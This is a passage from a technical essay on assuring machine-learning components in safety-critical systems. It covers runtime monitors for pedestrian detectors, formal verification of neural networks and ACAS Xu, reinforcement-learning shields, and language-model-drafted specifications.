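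The car's computer also limits what a monitor can do. F said that monitoring has to be "very light in its memory and compute footprint" and might even need a separate device. Interviewees also said that a monitor can make the system miss its timing requirements. At 70 km/h, waiting a tenth of a second for the monitor's output before braking adds almost two metres to the stopping distance. The brightness check needs almost no computing power, but a second network that examines every image might need as much as the detector.

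F raised a further cost, which is that a second check reduces the number of true detections. If a detector finds 99% of pedestrians and the monitor wrongly rejects 2% of those it finds, the share that survives is

0.99 × 0.98 ≈ 97%

The system now misses about three pedestrians in 100 instead of one. F thought the second check was good for safety but bad for overall performance. Safety and performance are harder to separate for an emergency brake. A monitor that can veto a detection protects people from needless braking but exposes pedestrians to more misses. If the monitor could trigger the brake by itself, it would reduce the misses, but the car would brake for the monitor's false alarms as well as the detector's. The team has to specify which of the two hazards the monitor should prevent and how much more of the other it will accept.

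### Should safety depend on the monitor?

According to Heyn and colleagues, companies often rely on a non-ML monitor to make the system safe because the standards fit learned models badly. B, a function developer, objected that this moves safety from the model to the monitor, and that "it should be the combination of the two that makes up safety".

There is a good case for the practice B criticised. Engineers can review a short program line by line, test it against a stated condition and develop it under ISO 26262. If the program keeps the car safe whatever the network does, the team can also retrain the network without rebuilding the main safety argument. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) includes a template for arguing that a system with a safety monitor and at least one ML element is safe, and another for arguing about an ML component itself, such as a sensor.

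EASA accepts similar reasoning for AI tools that aviation organisations use in their work. A tool may not need its own approval if its users verify its output fully and independently. The case for a monitor depends on the same two conditions, and both are hard to meet.

J described what keeping the monitor independent of the network involves in a car. ISO 26262 assigns safety-related parts an integrity level, from A to D, and leaves other parts to ordinary quality management. If the monitor has an integrity level and the network doesn't, engineers must show that the network can't interfere with the monitor, for instance by overwriting its memory. This complicates the design, but it is conventional engineering, and people know how to write such requirements.

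Fullness is the harder condition. Let p be the probability that the model fails dangerously in an encounter, and c the share of those failures that the monitor catches. To meet the earlier budget of one failure in a million encounters, the two must satisfy

p × (1 − c) ≤ 10⁻⁶

If the model fails once in 1,000 encounters, the monitor has to catch 99.9% of the failures. If the team claims nothing about the model, it has to assume that the model always fails (p = 1), and the monitor must catch 99.9999%. B's combination therefore allows a monitor that fails 1,000 times as often, but the team needs evidence about the model's failure rate and about how well the monitor works in the encounters where the model fails. For example, a monitor that uses the same camera as the model may fail in the same fog.

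Whether a simple monitor can be good enough depends on what it has to recognise. A radar measures the distance R to an object and the speed v at which the car is closing on it. With a reaction time t and braking at a rate a, a monitor could brake whenever

R < v × t + v² / (2 × a)

If a car approaches a stationary object at 70 km/h, reacts in 0.3 seconds and brakes at 8 m/s², the monitor would have to trigger braking about 29.5 metres from the object. This condition doesn't depend on recognising pedestrians or interpreting pixels, and engineers could check the program completely. But the car would also brake at full power for any harmless object that the radar detects in its path, and the SMIRK team identified needless braking as a hazard that can kill. To avoid it, the monitor would have to distinguish a person from a harmless object, which is the task that nobody could specify for the detector.

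Teams can use a second learned model as the runtime monitor. SMIRK's check for unfamiliar images, for example, is a trained network. A learned monitor is no longer simple, however. ISO/PAS 8800 covers AI that serves as a safety mechanism as well as AI that performs the main function, so the team would also have to write safety requirements, data requirements and thresholds for the monitor.

B seems to be right about pedestrian detection, because no simple monitor can recognise every dangerous miss. Relying on a monitor is much easier to justify when a few measured quantities can describe the danger. The networks that advise aircraft how to turn have only five inputs, so engineers could write a rule that blocks a left turn whenever another aircraft is within a certain distance on the left. They would still have to choose that distance and specify what the aircraft does instead.

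## Which inputs to formal verification are missing?

Almost none of the engineers in these studies talked about formal verification, so the link between their complaints and verification is an inference. It assumes that the property and the set of inputs come from the specification, which the engineers say they lack. The inference would be wrong if verification specialists wrote their own properties without a specification, and the studies can't rule this out because they included no such specialists.

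| What engineers report | What a verifier would lack | Example for a pedestrian detector |
|---|---|---|
| Vague operating conditions and data requirements | The set of inputs | Which images show "a pedestrian within 40 metres in rain" |
| Performance targets in place of safety properties | The property of the outputs | Which pedestrians the detector must never miss |
| No failure model for the network | Part of the model of the surroundings | How many images in a row the detector can get wrong |
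| Nobody in charge of the specification | Someone with the authority to accept the property | Who decides that 40 metres is far enough |

A tool that checks the brake program treats everything outside that program, including the detector, as surroundings, so failure models belong with the surroundings. If engineers knew that the detector, at ten images a second, never misses more than three in a row, they could allow for a delay of 0.3 seconds, or about 6 metres at 70 km/h. Without such a limit, the check has to cover the case where the detector never reports the pedestrian, and no brake program is safe in that case.

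A verification tool can run even if nobody has authority over the property it checks, but then nobody can say what a successful proof permits the company to do. The complaint that specifications lack owners has the weakest support, since the studies only suggest it. The evidence on operating conditions is much stronger, because engineers in several studies described that problem in detail.

### The pedestrian detector as a query

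Suppose a carmaker wants to prove that its detector finds every pedestrian within 40 metres in rain. If f is the network and X is the set of images that the claim covers, the query is

for every image x in X, f(x) reports the pedestrian

*Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) explains that, in practice, tools search for a counterexample. Here, that is an image in X in which the detector does not report the pedestrian. A tool can search X only if X is stated as a condition on the image's pixel values.

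"Within 40 metres" describes a distance on the street, which the pixel values don't determine. With a camera whose focal length is 1,000 pixels, an adult 1.7 metres tall at 41 metres and a child 1.2 metres tall at 29 metres both appear about 41 pixels high. Only the child belongs in X, so a figure's height in the image isn't enough to decide whether the image belongs there. The carmaker could define rain as at least two millimetres an hour, which is precise enough for a weather station but doesn't specify how the drops change each pixel.

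*Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) makes the same point about pictures of dogs and cats, and adds that if we could write down the difference, we probably wouldn't need a network. That isn't true of every task, because some answers are hard to find but easy to check. For example, someone who couldn't draw up a timetable can still check that it has no clashes. But checking that an image contains a pedestrian means recognising the pedestrian, which is the task the network was built for.

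Researchers have also tried training a second network to recognise the condition and defining X as the set of inputs that network accepts. This gives the tool a precise set, but the only evidence that the set matches real rain is how well the second network did in tests.

The output needs a definition too. "Reports the pedestrian" might mean that the detector draws a box covering most of the person, with a confidence of at least 0.5. The tool then needs the person's location in every image in X. The query also doesn't limit false alarms, so a detector that reports pedestrians everywhere in every image would satisfy it. The carmaker would need another query for images with nobody in the car's path, and that set is just as hard to define.

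### Small changes to labelled images

Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, explain how researchers usually get round the problem. A specification should cover only the inputs that a network will meet in use, but in most cases no precise mathematical definition of these inputs exists. Researchers therefore approximate them with small regions around the images they already have. For a labelled image a, the local robustness property is

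if |xᵢ − aᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i, then f(x) reports the pedestrian

where ε is the largest change allowed to any pixel value. The annotator has already decided that image a shows a pedestrian, and if ε is small enough, every other image in the region plainly shows the same one.

A proof of this kind covers far more inputs than any test could. If each of the 8,112 numbers in one of the verification competition's small colour images can stay the same or go up or down by one step, the proof covers up to 3⁸¹¹², or about 10³⁸⁷⁰, images.

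Yet all of them look the same to a person, and increasing ε doesn't solve the problem. If a pedestrian in a dark coat, with pixel values of 20, stands in front of a pale wall with values of 180, moving one pixel to the left changes the values along the edge of the coat by 160. The region then includes the new image only if ε is at least 160. But when ε reaches 80, the region already includes an image in which coat and wall both have a value of 100 and the pedestrian is invisible. Any region large enough to include the shifted image therefore also includes images without a visible pedestrian, for which the property makes no sense.

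The proof doesn't cover pedestrians who were not in the labelled images, or new streets, postures and kinds of weather. It also depends on the labels. If an annotator drew a box around a reflection in a shop window, the tool could prove that the detector reliably reports the reflection as a pedestrian. Cordeiro and colleagues give a general definition that doesn't use labels. It requires only that the output stay close to the output for the original image, so a detector can be proved robust even if it consistently misses a child.

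Designers want to know about all the relevant regions, according to *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025), but most tools check them one at a time. The results then tend to be reported as a percentage. *NNV3* (2026), which describes a verification tool, reports that two networks trained on census data passed one fairness check for 87% to 89% of the cases examined. Similarly, a carmaker that proved local robustness for 95% of its test images would have a proof for each of those images, but the 95% itself would be an average score with the usual weaknesses.

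### Scenes in place of pixels

Seshia, Desai and colleagues, in *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks*, survey the properties that researchers have written for networks. They consider it "very hard, if not impossible" to write a formal specification for a task that imitates human perception. For a car with automatic emergency braking, they turn the earlier idea of a minimum distance from every object into a formula:

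G [car moving ⇒ distance(car, object) > Δ]

G means "at all times", and Δ is the minimum safe distance. Someone still has to choose Δ, and the right value is not obvious. A car that had to stay two metres from everything could not drive down a narrow street with parked cars on both sides.

The formula also doesn't become a requirement on the detector. In earlier work, Seshia and colleagues had used a requirement on the whole system to narrow down which images matter to that system. They state that the result is guidance on where to look for counterexamples, not a specification for the network.

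They also suggest describing each input by facts about the scene, such as the positions of cars and pedestrians. They call the process that turns these facts into an image rendering. They use this to define a better kind of robustness, in which similar scenes must get similar answers. For example, moving a pedestrian one step to the left produces a similar scene, even though many pixels change.

The same idea would repair the carmaker's query:

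for every scene s in S, f(R(s)) reports the pedestrian

S can now be an ordinary set of conditions, such as a distance of 5 to 40 metres and rainfall of 2 to 20 millimetres an hour. An operational design domain written with numbers would supply many of these conditions, so the vagueness that engineers complain about matters here. But S would also have to cover clothing, posture, lighting and background, and this list, like the list of features for a dataset, has no natural end.

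The carmaker would also need R. A real camera image depends on the lens, the electronics, wet road surfaces and drops on the windscreen, and nobody has an exact formula for all of that. If R is a simulator, the proof covers only simulated images, and someone has to show that the detector behaves the same way on real ones. The tool must also reason about the simulator's calculations, in addition to the network's. Seshia and colleagues described the first attempts to work with scenes in this way as very preliminary.

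### Aircraft collision avoidance

Properties are much easier to write when a network's inputs have a physical meaning, as they do in ACAS Xu, a group of small networks that advise aircraft how to turn. Each network receives the distance to the other aircraft, the angle to it, its relative heading and the two speeds. Cordeiro and colleagues describe one property that the system's designers wrote. If the other aircraft is directly ahead and flying towards this one, the network must not advise "clear of conflict", meaning that no turn is needed.

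"Directly ahead" is as vague as "in rain" until someone puts numbers on it, but engineers can define it with numbers alone, without describing what an aircraft looks like. The angle to the other aircraft has to be close to 0 degrees and its relative heading close to 180. The set of inputs is complete once the engineers decide how close these angles must be and set bounds on the distance and the two speeds.

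The designers of ACAS Xu had another advantage over the makers of a pedestrian detector. They had already computed a large table of collision-avoidance rules, and used the networks to compress it to about a thousandth of its size. Each situation therefore had a right answer before anyone trained a network. This makes it a good demonstration of what tools can prove, but an unusually easy case for writing specifications.

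Even when a property is clearly stated, someone who understands the system has to decide whether a violation means the network or the property is wrong. One property required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-rated advice when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. An early check found real counterexamples in 35 of the networks. The behaviour turned out to be acceptable, because the networks are strongly biased toward repeating the previous advice.

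Properties of single networks also don't show that two aircraft will avoid each other. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, tried to prove that they will. For this they needed two further inputs:

- **Unsafe states.** They used an existing definition of a near mid-air collision, in which the aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally with no vertical separation.
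- **A model of motion.** Their aircraft keeps a constant speed, receives new advice every second and turns at 1.5 or 3 degrees a second. The other aircraft flies straight.

They also assumed perfect sensors and immediate compliance with the advice. A real system would face much worse conditions, but one that fails under these can't be safe in general. They worked backwards from the unsafe states and usually found a near collision within a minute. In one case, the aircraft was already moving out of the other's path when the system turned it back into it.

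Random testing rarely finds such cases. Bak and Tran simulated 150 million encounters in which the aircraft started at different altitudes. They found an average of 0.07 near collisions per 1.5 million encounters, or about one in 21 million.

They did prove a modified system safe under narrower conditions, with the aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The modification rounds positions, speeds and headings to a grid before the networks use them. The proof took about 32 minutes and covered 3.7 million cases. But 1,000 feet per second is about 1,100 km/h, which is faster than airliners normally cruise, and the original system had a near collision at 964 feet per second. An engineer can always make a property provable by narrowing the conditions, so somebody has to check that the remaining conditions are still useful.

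The result is an example of the argument by Kroll and colleagues that good properties of a component don't establish safety. The property about an aircraft directly ahead covers one piece of advice at one moment, but whether a collision happens depends on a sequence of advice and on how the aircraft responds.

### Cost limits and shields

Most of the interviewees worked with models that learn from labelled examples. In reinforcement learning, a program instead learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Engineers use it mainly for control, such as deciding when to brake. Seshia and colleagues note that specifications in this field have traditionally been reward and cost functions. Part of the specification must therefore exist before training starts, though it may not be a good one.

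In constrained training, the program looks for behaviour that does the following:

maximise J_R, subject to J_C ≤ d

J_R is the expected total reward, J_C is the expected total cost and d is the limit on J_C. Someone has to decide which events carry a cost, how large each cost is and what the limit is. Suppose an engineer gives a collision a cost of 10 and a near miss a cost of 1, and sets d at 0.1 per trip. A car then meets the limit whether it has ten near misses or one collision in 100 trips. J_C is an average, so the limit has the same weakness as a recall target unless the engineer chooses the costs carefully.

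A shield is a runtime check that blocks any action that could lead to an unsafe state. It can rule out individual failures, which a cost limit can't, but it needs a list of unsafe states and a model of which states can follow each action. The model matters as much as the list. A shield that used the radar monitor's braking rule, which assumes a deceleration of 8 m/s², would intervene 29.5 metres from a stationary object at 70 km/h. If the road is wet and the car can brake at only 5 m/s², it would hit the object at about 43 km/h.

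Proofs about learned controllers are possible when someone supplies these inputs. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which researchers trained controllers, including one for an emergency braking system, by reinforcement learning and then verified them together with a model of the physical system.

None of the interview studies covers how engineers choose cost limits or define unsafe states. Engineers may find these tasks easier than specifying perception, because distance and speed are already numbers.

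### Is scale the real obstacle?

A rival explanation is that tools couldn't verify a car's detector even if someone supplied a perfect specification. Ladner and colleagues, who run the annual competition for these tools, still call neural network verification an open problem. According to *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026), checking local robustness exactly is NP-hard, so every known method can take exponentially longer as networks grow.

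Many networks are hard to verify because their units behave like switches. A ReLU, the most common kind, passes on a positive number and replaces a negative one with zero. One ACAS Xu network has 300 of these, so a tool may in principle have to check 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, combinations of on and off. Good tools rule out most combinations without checking them individually, but hard properties often still take an impractical amount of computing. A network that interprets street scenes can be much larger, with millions of adjustable weights.

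Checking the code that will run in the product is harder still. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) found that networks of 64 to 512 neurons are at the upper limit of what tools for this can handle. Many verification tools assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, and Cordeiro and colleagues point out that a proof for the exact network may not hold for the rounded one. The model of the component, which seems to be the one input engineers already have, is therefore also incomplete.

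Small image classifiers show that scale is not the only obstacle to formal verification. A standard exercise is to verify a network that reads handwritten digits from images of 28 by 28 pixels. Current tools can easily handle some of these networks, but researchers still can't prove that one reads every 7 as a 7, because nobody can define the set of all images of a 7. They prove local robustness around particular images instead.

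Other properties are easy to write down but hard for tools to prove. Global robustness, for example, requires a network to give similar outputs for any two inputs that are close together, anywhere in the input space. People can state this without defining what counts as a pedestrian, but to prove it, a tool has to reason about two copies of the network at once, over every possible input.

Both obstacles are therefore real, and Zheng and colleagues name both. For perception, though, the difficulty of writing specifications seems to determine what researchers attempt. *The CAISAR Platform* (2025) says that work concentrates on local robustness because any other specification is hard to write for images or text. CAISAR is a tool for writing specifications, so its developers have some interest in emphasising this problem, but the digit example supports their claim.

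Faster verification tools would not help much. *NNV3* reports verifying three randomly chosen properties of a perception-scale model in 111 to 132 seconds each, and presents this as a demonstration of feasibility. At two minutes each, checking 10,000 images would take one computer about 14 days. A carmaker could easily run those checks, but the results would cover only a small region around each image.

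Better specification languages have a similar limit. Ladner and colleagues report that a new version of the competition's standard language appeared in 2026. Engineers can now write properties that involve several networks or nonlinear formulas, which they couldn't do in the old version. A carmaker could use this to compare a retrained detector with its predecessor, but it would still need to know which differences between the two are dangerous.

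### What partial properties can do

A property can be useful even if it covers only part of what safety requires, so engineers needn't wait for a complete specification. For example, *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading* (2026) tested models that predict whether an earthquake will make the ground slide sideways. The models' inputs are physical quantities, so the researchers could specify how predictions should respond to them. The tool checked each specification in under a second, and even the most tightly constrained model failed at least one. Testing a grid of inputs can also find violations, but unlike formal verification, it can't show that there are none.

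A brake controller could have similar partial properties. For example, if the pedestrian is closer and everything else is the same, the controller should brake at least as hard. Seshia and colleagues call this monotonicity. It doesn't establish that the car stops in time, but a controller that violates it almost certainly has a fault.

Engineers can also prove something about the rest of the car by making an explicit assumption about the detector. Zheng and colleagues recommend this approach, in which each component has a contract that states what it assumes and what it should deliver. Suppose the detector's contract is that it never misses a pedestrian in more than three images in a row and places each one within two metres of the true position. At 70 km/h, the car needs

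29.5 m to react and stop + 5.8 m for the missed images + 2 m for the position error = 37.3 m

A detector that works from 40 metres would therefore be good enough, with a small margin. A tool could prove this for every speed up to 70 km/h, given a model of the brakes.

Only tests, not the proof, can support the claim that the detector satisfies its contract, and the earlier failure budget shows how many tests are needed when failures are rare. But testers would know from the contract to look for four misses in a row, which matter far more than the average number of misses. The carmaker and its supplier would also have a condition that both could check.

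The main risk is that people will read too much into a partial proof, just as customers misread accuracy scores. A manager who hears that the company has "formally verified" a detector may not ask which property the proof covers.

### Specifications drafted by language models

Since engineers find formal properties hard to write, some researchers want language models to produce the first draft. Zheng and colleagues point out that much of the necessary knowledge already exists in ordinary language, in regulations, accident reports and operating procedures. They describe two systems that turn such documents into tests. TARGET translates traffic rules into a small formal language, checks the result against the rules of that language, and turns it into scenes for a driving simulator. SAFE does something similar with accident reports, including their road sketches. Neither system produces proofs,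 but a traffic rule in a formal language could also become a property for a verifier to check.

Zheng and colleagues insist that people treat such drafts as hypotheses. They list checks for whether a draft follows the language's grammar, has consistent types, can be satisfied, can be traced part by part to requirements, and agrees with how the system behaves. They also cite work on conventional software in which verifiers test a draft and a program refines it until a version passes. Their paper is a research agenda, so it offers arguments and examples but no measured success rate.

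An invented example shows what these checks can catch. Suppose a language model reads that drivers must keep a safe distance from pedestrians, and drafts this property:

G [car moving ⇒ distance(car, pedestrian) > 20 m]

The draft requirement has correct grammar and types. It can be satisfied, since a parked car satisfies it, and it traces back to a real rule. But careful drivers would violate it on every street with people on the pavement, so comparing it with recordings of their driving would show that it is too strict.

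If the model then changed 20 metres to 20 centimetres, the property would pass every check. Careful drivers would satisfy it, and accident reports wouldn't expose the mistake, because a car that hits someone violates this version too. Yet the property would allow a car to pass 30 centimetres from a child at 70 km/h. Comparison with ordinary driving is good at finding properties that forbid too much, but it can easily miss the dangerous ones, which forbid too little.

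Shaw gives a reason to expect such mistakes. Much of what experts know is never written down, so it barely appears in the data language models learn from. She describes a chemical company that moved its operators into a central control room and found that they controlled the plant less well than expected. When experienced operators had walked around the plant, new smells and changes in sound had warned them of trouble, but the control room instruments didn't record these. A language model that drafted safety requirements from the plant's documents would probably leave out these warning signs too.

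Correct notation in a formal draft can also hide the fact that its terms are undefined. A language model can easily write "for every image x, if pedestrian(x) and rain(x), then f(x) reports the pedestrian", but pedestrian(x) and rain(x) are only names until someone provides a way to calculate them from pixels. Zheng and colleagues would avoid this by writing properties about objects and distances instead of images. Engineers could then verify the planning and braking software, but they would still rely on tests for the step from image to object.

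They also want each draft to record its source, its assumptions and the checks it has passed, so that people can review it. The reviewer would have to be able to decide questions such as how close a car may come to a child, and many ML projects don't seem to have given anyone that job.
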